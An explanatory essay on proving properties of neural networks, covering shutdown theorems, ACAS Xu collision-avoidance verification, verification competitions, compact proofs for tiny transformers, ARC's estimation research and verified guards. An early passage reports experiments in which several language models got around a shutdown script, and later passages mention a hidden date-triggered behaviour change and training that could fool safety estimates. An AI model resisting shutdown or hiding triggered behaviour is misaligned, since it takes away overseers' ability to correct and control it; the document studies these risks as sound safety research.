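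Thornley answers that training may not produce this respect. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, the agent may draw the wrong lesson from correct rewards, and nobody can yet check which lesson it has learned. A capable agent might also work against its developers during training. The dispute is about what training does, so neither side can settle it with a theorem about ideal agents.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to prove that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. They assume that the agent has learned some reward function that fits its training, and that every function that fits is equally likely. In the new situation, the agent can either shut down or move to states that it can revisit indefinitely. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with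 the reward for one of those states gives a new function that fits the training equally well, because training reached neither shutdown nor those states. A sufficiently patient agent that follows the new function will avoid shutdown. When there are many such states, most of the candidate functions lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

The weak point is the assumption that all the candidates are equally likely. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. Training does shape behaviour in new situations, but does not guarantee it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related objection that a fact about most possible value functions is weak evidence of how one actual agent will behave.

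Experiments have had mixed results. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others, its rate fell to 2%. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, all three models tested stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to carry out the shutdown.

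If an agent maximised a fixed utility function, rephrasing a sentence would make it obedient only if the new wording changed what it expected to gain. These models may simply have been unsure which instruction to follow. That is reassuring about their motives, but it also means that their obedience depends on wording, which none of the theorems accounts for. *ShutdownMod* (2026) turns records of an agent's behaviour into shutdown tests, so models can be tested in many more settings. Applying Nayebi's or Thornley's theorem to one of these models, however, would require showing that its weights satisfy the theorem's conditions in situations that no test has covered.

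## A collision-avoidance neural network

A verifier can prove how a small network behaves in situations that no test has covered. The best-known example is a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system's designers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to do the same job in less than three megabytes. Simulation alone cannot show that such networks are safe, because even the 1.5 million simulated encounters in an earlier test programme leave gaps between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove what the networks do in those gaps.

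### Five numbers in, five scores out

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to that of the aircraft using the network, and the two speeds. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees per second. The previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks to use.

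The network has 300 units in six layers between its input and output. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer plus a constant, and passes on ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. It covers every input for which:

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
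- the intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- the intruder's heading differs from one's own by at least 3.10 radians, where 3.14 would be exactly opposite
- one's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960.

"Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score for any of these inputs. Katz and colleagues proved that this holds for each of the 42 networks they tested, taking just under eight hours in total.

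The theorem covers infinitely many inputs, but it provides limited reassurance about safety. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting, and a turn of 3 degrees per second makes almost no difference in that time. The property also excludes only one wrong answer, so a network that advised turning the wrong way would still satisfy it.

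Other properties gave mixed results. If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a fixed limit. Katz and colleagues proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. They also expected that "clear of conflict" would never have the worst score in this situation, but 35 of 36 networks had counterexamples. The mistake was in the specification, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, and this turned out to be acceptable. A counterexample to another property exposed a fault in one network. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network could give advice other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict". The verifier took 11 hours to find such an input. It confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had also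 shown, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

### Splitting on the units

A ReLU unit is active if its sum is positive, in which case it outputs that sum. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are active, the whole network becomes a linear function of its inputs, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input in the region breaks the specification. A verifier could check every combination of active and inactive units, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

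Katz and colleagues proved that no trick is likely to avoid this in every case, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network once, but finding one is at least as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof builds logic out of ReLU units. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

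is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. This is the logical "or". Subtracting a value from 1 gives "not", and adding up the results shows whether every condition in a list holds. A network can therefore encode any puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of such conditions, and a verifier that was fast on every network would solve all these puzzles quickly.

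The ACAS Xu networks are easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems. It treats each unit's input sum and output as separate variables, lets them be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only after five repairs have failed. The proofs about the head-on encounter needed 52,080 splits in all, or about 1,240 per network. General-purpose solvers did much worse. Z3 failed to answer any of eight simpler questions about two of the networks within four hours each, while Reluplex answered each in at most 93 seconds.

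Reluplex avoided most of the splitting by tracking how large or small each unit's sum could be. A unit whose sum must lie between 2 and 5 is always active, so it doesn't need to be split. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds determined whether each of the others was active. Larger input regions leave more units undetermined. In one test of whether a network's advice stays the same close to a given input, the proof took 6 seconds when each input number could change by up to 0.01 and four hours when it could change by up to 0.1.

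### Bounds that remember where a value came from

Later verifiers rely on bounds even more. The simplest way to compute them is to work forward through the network with intervals. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two units a and b both compute ReLU(x), and the output is y = a − b. The true output is always 0. But interval arithmetic uses only the range of each unit, 0 to 1, and not the fact that both units depend on the same x. It therefore bounds y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct but too wide to be useful.

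Linear bound propagation keeps that connection. It records each unit's value as a linear expression in the inputs, or bounds it between two such expressions. Since x is never negative here, a = x and b = x, so y = x − x = 0.

The method has to approximate when a unit could be either active or inactive. Let x range from −1 to 1 instead. ReLU(x) now has a corner at 0, so no single line equals it, but it always lies on or below the line (x + 1)/2. It also lies on or above the line αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 1/2, the largest possible output is

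y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2

and by the same reasoning y is at least −1/2. Intervals alone would still give −1 to 1. The slope matters, because with α = 0 or α = 1 the upper bound would again be 1. A verifier can therefore search for the slopes that give the tightest bounds.

If the specification requires y ≤ 0.6, the proof is finished. If it requires y ≤ 0.1, the bound of 1/2 is too loose, and the verifier splits the problem at x = 0. When x ≥ 0, both units equal x, and when x ≤ 0, both equal 0. The output is 0 in each case, so the specification holds.

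This combination is called branch-and-bound. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region, splits it only if the bounds are inconclusive, and repeats this for each part. In the name of the leading program, α,β-CROWN, α stands for the adjustable slopes and β for additional adjustable numbers that bring the conditions of each split, such as x ≥ 0, into the calculation of the bounds. The calculations are simple arithmetic on large grids of numbers, so a graphics processor can handle many parts of the problem at once. Linear bounds alone give a sound verifier, and splitting makes it complete for ReLU networks, given enough time.

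### From days to two minutes

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. The 2025 competition included 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, based on the original ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three programs answered all 186, proving that the property held in 139 cases and refuting it in 47. The questions included all five on which Reluplex had run out of time. One of the three programs did not use a graphics processor.

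Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again, answering 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately simple program that looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, without splitting, answered 1,551, so nearly half of the questions did not need branch-and-bound.

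The networks in the competition vary widely in size and purpose:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | The aircraft settles into a stable state |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the encounter |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to a picture do not change its label |
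| Predictor of a part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | More wear never raises the prediction, among others |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not change the label |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, as Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, but the difficulty also depends on how many units are on for some of the inputs being checked and off for others. A large region of inputs can produce many such units even in a small network. If only one pixel of a picture changes, most units in a huge network stay either on or off.

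A verifier is also a large program, and it may be wrong. At the 2025 verification competition, a program called NNV, which can fall back on a statistical method for large networks, reported proofs of 190 of 200 properties of two image classifiers. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of the results conflicted. After allowing for small rounding differences, the organisers counted 19 wrong answers against NNV. The competition now includes networks in which researchers have hidden counterexamples, to catch verifiers that report false properties as proved. Another set of test networks encodes logic puzzles with known answers, using units much like those in the NP-completeness proof.

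### How the architecture changes the problem

NP-completeness applies to networks made of ReLU units that run once and stop. Other designs can make the question easier or harder to settle in principle:

| Architecture | Exact verification |
|---|---|
| ReLU network | NP-complete |
| Network with smooth units (logistic or tanh) | Decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true |
| Recurrent ReLU network, fixed number of steps | NP-complete |
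| Recurrent network, unlimited steps, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Transformer, inputs of any length, exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Transformer, inputs of any length, fixed precision | Decidable, but some versions take exponential time |

Smooth units curve gradually instead of having a corner, so splitting never makes them exactly linear. In Muehlhauser's interview *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Tacchella describes how he and Luca Pulina verified small networks of this kind in 2009. They replaced the network with a coarser one that computes with intervals. If the coarse version met the specification, so did the real one. Otherwise, they ran the real network on the suspect inputs, and if it met the specification there, they made the intervals finer and tried again. This process might never end, but in practice a reasonable number of rounds was often enough.

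Tacchella adds that any logic that includes such functions directly is undecidable. This claim is too strong for the logistic function and tanh, which are defined using the exponential function. In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that the arithmetic of real numbers with the exponential function is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture about exponentials and algebraic equations is true.

A recurrent network feeds its output back into itself. If it runs for ten steps, a verifier can treat it as an ordinary network with ten copies of the same layers. With unlimited steps and exact arithmetic, the digits of a single number can serve as unlimited memory, so the network can carry out any computation and the halting problem applies to it. Marco Sälzer and colleagues proved a similar undecidability result for transformers, the architecture of today's language models. They also showed that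 the problem becomes decidable when every number has a fixed number of digits, as in real computers, although some versions still take exponential time in the worst case.

Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that simple bounds no longer settle units they had settled before. The new network gives the same outputs, but proving its properties takes longer. A developer can also train a network so that its properties are easy to prove.

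### Training for proof

Ordinary training adjusts the weights according to the network's answers on individual examples. Training for verifiability also computes bounds on the outputs for a whole region around each example, and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong answer. A common recipe mixes two penalties:

(1 − w) × (penalty for the worst nearby input that a search finds) + w × (penalty for the worst output that the bounds allow)

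Raising w makes the network easier to verify but tends to make it less accurate, because the bounds include outputs that never occur. In the example y = a − b, interval bounds allow −1 although the output is always 0. Training can avoid the penalty by shrinking the weights on both units, even where two large values that nearly cancel could have been useful.

Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained this way. Four of them sort small colour photographs into ten categories. One labelled 83.5% of the test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN also proved that the label stays correct if every colour value changes by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the provable share fell to 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time, after 1,000 seconds per picture, on 14.3% of the pictures for the wider network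 and 6.6% for the narrower one. For changes of up to 8, the corresponding narrow network labelled 57.2% of the pictures correctly, and the provable share was 35.5%. The best networks trained only for accuracy label more than 95% of these pictures correctly, so a buyer who needs good labels will usually prefer them. Dolcetti and colleagues also consider the loss of accuracy a limit on practical use.

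These verifiers treat the weights only as numbers in a calculation. A proof based on the network's mechanism might require less strict conditions on training, but someone would first have to discover that mechanism.

### From the network to the world

The ACAS Xu properties can be written because every input has a meaning, so an engineer can express "straight ahead" as a condition on one angle. A camera supplies many thousands of colour values, and nobody can write a formula that is true of exactly the pictures that contain a pedestrian. Most properties of image networks therefore start from one photograph and require that the label stay the same under small changes. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow can satisfy this requirement by making the same mistake on every slightly altered copy. The provable shares above exclude such cases, but only because people had labelled the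 test pictures, and no theorem covers new pictures from the camera.

Researchers have tried to restore meaning to the inputs by placing an image-generating network in front of the original one. In one competition entry, the image generator draws a road scene from the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier can treat the two as one network with five inputs and check that the estimated distance always stays close to the given one. This property concerns distance instead of pixels, but it covers only scenes that the image generator can draw. A real camera might record fog or a fallen tree that never appears in those scenes.

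The proof about the sentence classifier has a similar gap. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and researchers draw a box around the lists for several rewordings of the same sentence. The verifier proves that the small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Nobody has proved that a new rewording will fall inside the box, because that depends on the language model, which is far too large for these methods.

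Even where the inputs are clear, proving what advice the network gives does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues left open whether an aircraft that follows the ACAS Xu advice will stay clear of the intruder. Proving that requires a world model of how both aircraft move. Some competition questions include a world model. In one set of control problems, the verifier has to determine whether a system that starts in a safe region will stay there, which is the same kind of invariant as the thermostat's. These systems have only two to six changing quantities, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions, proving half and refuting half. For the quadrotor in the table, the world model is itself a neural network, trained to imitate the aircraft's motion. The theorem therefore applies only to the imitated motion, and someone still has to show that the real aircraft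 moves in nearly the same way.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

The proofs usually treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 still gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last binary digit. Starting with 16,777,216, adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Different machines may add up a unit's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores on each. If two pieces of advice have almost equal scores, the difference can change which one the system gives.

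The organisers of VNN-COMP ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated the specification on one machine but not on another. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the stated conditions exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software. If the output falls short of violating the specification by at most 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another verifier's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since even the reference run rounds its results.

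For the head-on encounter, engineers could allow for rounding by proving that the score for "clear of conflict" exceeds the lowest score by at least some margin, and that rounding shifts each score by less than half that margin. The network would then never advise "clear of conflict" there on any machine to which the rounding bound applies, although rounding could still change which other advice it gives.

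Rounding inside the verifier is a separate danger. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the errors small. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness. Some newer programs round every bound outwards, so the true value always stays inside. Another solution is to have the verifier write out a proof that a small checker can confirm with exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, which does not yet require them.

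## Small transformers and the step to language models

The verifiers for the collision-avoidance networks work without an explanation of how a network arrives at its advice. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find such an explanation by working backwards from the weights to the algorithm the network has learned. Someone who knows the algorithm might be able to prove something about every input with far less calculation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small transformers.

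### The largest of four numbers

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. In an attention step, it gives each token a score, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes information from the tokens in proportion to their shares. Language models alternate many such steps with layers of ordinary units. The models that Gross and colleagues studied have one attention step, no other layers and about 8,300 weights. Each model reads four tokens, which are whole numbers from 0 to 63, and has to output the largest.

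Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starting weights. On average, the models answered 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly. They had all learned much the same algorithm, which has two parts:

1. The model pays more attention to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies a number's share by about 3.4.
2. The model copies what it attends to, so the more attention 60 gets, the higher the output score for the answer 60.

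If the input is 60, 59, 59, 59, the 60 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 59s share the other 47%, so the model outputs 60 by a narrow margin. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of the four is that small in only one input in 7,000.

The theorems have the form "this model answers at least a fraction b of all inputs correctly". Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this design. The second is that calculation, carried out on one model's weights. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the calculation, because the general argument is short by comparison.

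### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. There are 64⁴ (16,777,216) inputs, and running them all takes about 141 trillion operations. For models that read 20 numbers, the same method would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

The way attention works makes most of these runs unnecessary. Take the input 12, 30, 60, 7, and compare the right answer, 60, with a wrong one such as 59. If we ignore the order of the numbers, which has little effect, each number contributes a fixed amount c for or against 60, and 60 wins if the total is positive. (Turning scores into shares divides the total by a positive number, so its sign stays the same.) The total is the average of two others:

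c(12) + c(30) + c(60) + c(7) = ½ [2c(12) + c(60) + c(7)] + ½ [2c(30) + c(60) + c(7)]

The brackets are the totals for the inputs 12, 12, 60, 7 and 30, 30, 60, 7. If the model is right about both, it must also be right about 12, 30, 60, 7. The proof therefore has to consider only the largest number, the last number and one other, which makes at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations. The order of the numbers has a small effect, so the proof assumes the least favourable order. This takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than before. The guaranteed accuracy drops to 95.3%, because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever the model might fail on one of the simpler inputs used to check it. For models that read 20 numbers, a proof of this kind took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

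A still shorter proof can consider only two numbers at a time, and for this it needs the learned algorithm. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so the proof can let the worst of them stand for all the others. It also has to find the worst case for each part of the model separately, which can be too pessimistic. Suppose that one part does worst when the largest number is 10 and another when it is 50. Adding the two worst cases amounts to assuming that the largest number is 10 and 50 at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving most of the second part's dependence on the largest number into the first part, so that only a small remainder has a separate worst case. This trick doubled the guarantee at about the same cost:

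| What the proof goes through | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers, with the trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two numbers, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

They tried 102 kinds of proof, and the shorter ones generally gave weaker guarantees. How much weaker depended partly on how well the explanation fitted the model. Some proofs replace the full grid of attention scores with a simple pattern in which only a number's size matters. In models that followed this pattern more closely, proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees, although closeness of fit accounted for at most about 40% of the variation.

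*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of interpretability research. Researchers usually test an explanation by disabling the parts of the model it leaves out and checking that the model still works on some inputs. A compact proof in effect assigns those parts the most damaging values, so a vague explanation yields a weak guarantee.

These theorems guarantee only average accuracy, whereas the collision-avoidance theorems covered every input in a region. A guarantee of 95.3% allows up to 790,000 wrong answers, although the models actually give about 13,000. A guarantee about the average can't rule out a particular mistake, even a disastrous one.

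### Errors that could all point the same way

The grid of attention scores is the product of four smaller grids of weights. The simple pattern matches this product closely, but checking the match directly requires multiplying the four grids together. To shorten the proof, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying the smaller grids one by one and assuming that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless.

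A rough calculation shows why. The smaller grids are 32 numbers wide where they meet, so each entry in the product of the four leftovers is a sum of 32³, or 32,768, terms. Suppose every number in the leftovers is either e or −e, at random. Positive and negative terms then mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about √32,768 × e⁴, or 181 × e⁴. But unless the proof can rule out all the terms having the same sign, its bound has to be 32,768 × e⁴, which is 181 times as large. In a model 10,000 numbers wide, each further multiplication would multiply this ratio by a hundred.

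The errors do not line up like this, but a proof needs a reason why they don't. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short reason that a person could understand. In those cases, the errors would cancel because nothing makes them line up, and the only way to confirm that would be to do the whole calculation.

Later compact proofs covered transformers trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and on more general operations of the same kind. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), these proofs also gave useful guarantees, and more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. All of them concern small networks that do a single mathematical task. Researchers wrote the proofs by hand, which the paper describes as the main obstacle to extending them to larger models. It proposes deriving proofs from a sparse crosscoder,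 an extra network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. AI systems that write proofs may also help with the labour, but they can't find a short reason for the errors to cancel if none exists.

Other researchers prove less ambitious statements about transformers. Interpretability researchers often observe what a model attends to on a single input. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that such an observation holds for every input within a set distance of the original. They can certify, for example, that the same few tokens keep getting the most attention. Theorems about a model's mechanism are unusual, but this one covers only inputs close to the original.

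### Estimates open to revision

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on the four-number models, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Its researchers want to reason from the weights, as in a proof, but they are willing to give up certainty. They rely on the presumption of independence, which means they assume two quantities are unrelated unless someone knows a reason why they should be related, and they revise the estimate if someone later finds one.

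Mathematicians use this presumption to estimate how many pairs of primes below a million differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, about one pair in (ln n)² would qualify, or 6,250 pairs. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate to 12,500. Independence would also give n and n + 2 a 4/9 chance of both avoiding multiples of 3, but the real chance is 1/3, since one of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3 and here it has to be n + 1. That reduces the estimate to about 9,370. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and the other primes bring it to about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169. None of this is a proof, and an undiscovered relation between n and n + 2 could have made the final estimate wrong.

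The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses another example to show how such estimates differ from sampling. Every number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.04. Under the presumption of independence, those 1,000 scores are no evidence about the rest, so the estimate is 40 divided by 2³⁰, which is practically zero. If the presumption is right, the true average is probably within about 0.00003 of zero, while a sample of 1,000 is typically off by 0.03.

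Refusing to generalise from a sample also matters for AI, because a network might behave well on every input anyone tries. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling its behaviour before then would give no warning, but the instructions that make it change must be somewhere in its weights.

*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) introduced the matching sampling principle, which is ARC's central conjecture. According to this principle, for any architecture, some method of reasoning from the weights is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. If its broadest form is true, researchers could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

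### A network's average output, without running it

The clearest success so far is with networks that have random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of ordinary layered networks whose inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. Their algorithm calculates how each layer changes the distribution of the numbers passing through it, without running the network on any input.

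Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An exact formula shows that ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) each have mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. A unit in the next layer receives z = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂), which has mean 0 and variance 0.68, and outputs ReLU(z). If z were also normally distributed, the average output would be 0.33. The actual average is 0.28 because z is not quite normal; for example, it is exactly 0 a quarter of the time.

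This error shrinks in a wide network, where z combines hundreds of numbers and is much closer to a normal distribution. The algorithm can reduce the error further by tracking higher cumulants, which measure how a distribution departs from the normal shape.

In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions of the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. An event with a one in 570,000 chance will almost certainly not occur in 5,695 sample runs, so sampling can't usefully estimate its probability. With about the same amount of arithmetic, the algorithm estimated such probabilities with a typical error below 30%. In networks with eight hidden layers, however, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The code also often runs slower than sampling, despite doing less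 arithmetic, because nobody has seriously optimised it.

Wu and colleagues also proved that for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth, their method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given small error. The theorem covers the estimator's average error over random choices of weights. It does not limit the error for any one network, and training makes weights far from random.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder. Training creates relations between units that the algorithm would miss, just as the first estimate of the prime pairs missed the effect of dividing by 3. ARC hopes to record these relations as they form and give them to the estimator as "advice".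 Examining only the finished network might not be enough, since most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its text except which outputs it gives.

Developers could then train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe. But training might lower the estimate by finding weights for which the presumption of independence fails, without removing the danger. A sound verifier would not have this problem, because it never approves an unsafe system, however that system was trained. ARC wants estimators that withstand such training, but it does not yet have one for language models.

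Researchers have tried related methods on language models with one to four layers, to estimate how often a model produces a particular rare token. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity were more accurate than plain sampling. Importance sampling methods were the most accurate. They still require running the model, but on inputs chosen because they are likely to produce the token, and they then correct the estimate for that choice.

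### Readable neurons and unproven models

Nobody can yet predict from a large language model's weights how well it will do even a simple task. In *returning to arc*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anyone can test it on randomly generated maths problems and see that it solves most of them, but no one can calculate its success rate by analysing how it works. Christiano thinks it very likely that every such regularity has an explanation. He puts the odds below even that a search could find the explanation about as easily as training found the behaviour. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

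In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire gave a more hopeful account of what is inside these models in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Many researchers had believed that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it responds to the pointed, V-shaped outlines found in both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, he estimates that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

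In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. But Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose.

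Nanda's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering before Cammarata's essay appeared. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift over the previous year towards directly solving problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence and measuring progress empirically.

Even if Cammarata's figures are right, they cover only single neurons, and a complete account of a model has to explain how its neurons work together. Nanda gives the example of a neuron that responds to pointed objects but becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A list of what each neuron responds to would not reveal that plan.

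A proof needs more than a correct label for each neuron. "Responds to pointed shapes" does not specify how strongly the neuron responds to everything else, and a worst-case proof has to add up all those small responses. Gross and colleagues understood both parts of their models' algorithm and had measured them, yet their shortest useful proofs guaranteed only about 70% accuracy for models that were right 99.92% of the time. Readable neurons may be more useful for ARC's estimates, which can treat small leftover responses as unrelated unless there is evidence that they are connected. But if a model had a hidden plan, those responses would be connected, and the estimate would be wrong until someone noticed.

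An estimate for a language model would also need a description of its inputs and a definition of catastrophe. ARC is willing to describe the inputs using samples of what people ask, because the world has not been shaped to fool the developers, whereas training may have shaped the model to look good to them. Sampling is reasonable for ordinary users, but attackers choose the messages most likely to make the model fail, and a low average failure rate does not limit how often those messages succeed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the question of what behaviour to reward the most neglected part of ARC's programme.

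Nobody has yet used the weights of a large language model to prove a useful limit on how often it will lie or cause harm. A claim that it will *never* write a certain sentence would usually be false. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, and chatbots usually choose tokens at random according to those probabilities. Every sentence therefore has some chance of appearing, however small, unless something outside the network blocks it.

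## Unproven minds behind proven guards

A short program can keep a language model from ever showing its user one particular sentence. It compares each reply with the sentence and removes any match. Programmers can prove that this works without knowing anything about the model. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the proof concerns only the short program. A guard is a simple verified component like this one, which checks or replaces the actions an unverified component proposes. The guarantee covers only the rule the guard enforces, so a paraphrase of the sentence would get through.

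### A shield for a robot

Some harmful actions are hard to recognise because the harm comes several steps later. Suppose a neural network drives a robot along a row of floor squares towards a wall. On each turn the network can raise the speed by one (up to 4), keep it the same, or brake, which lowers it by one. The robot then moves forward as many squares as its new speed. A guard that blocked only the moves that hit the wall would act too late. At speed 3 with one free square ahead, even braking moves the robot two squares, so it crashes whatever the network does.

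The guard therefore needs to know from which states the robot can always avoid a crash, where a state consists of a speed and a number of free squares. To find them, start with all the states and remove those in which every action causes a crash. Then remove those in which every action either causes a crash or leads to a state that is already gone, and repeat this until nothing changes. The numbers in the table show the round in which each unsafe state drops out:

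| Speed | 0 free squares | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | safe |

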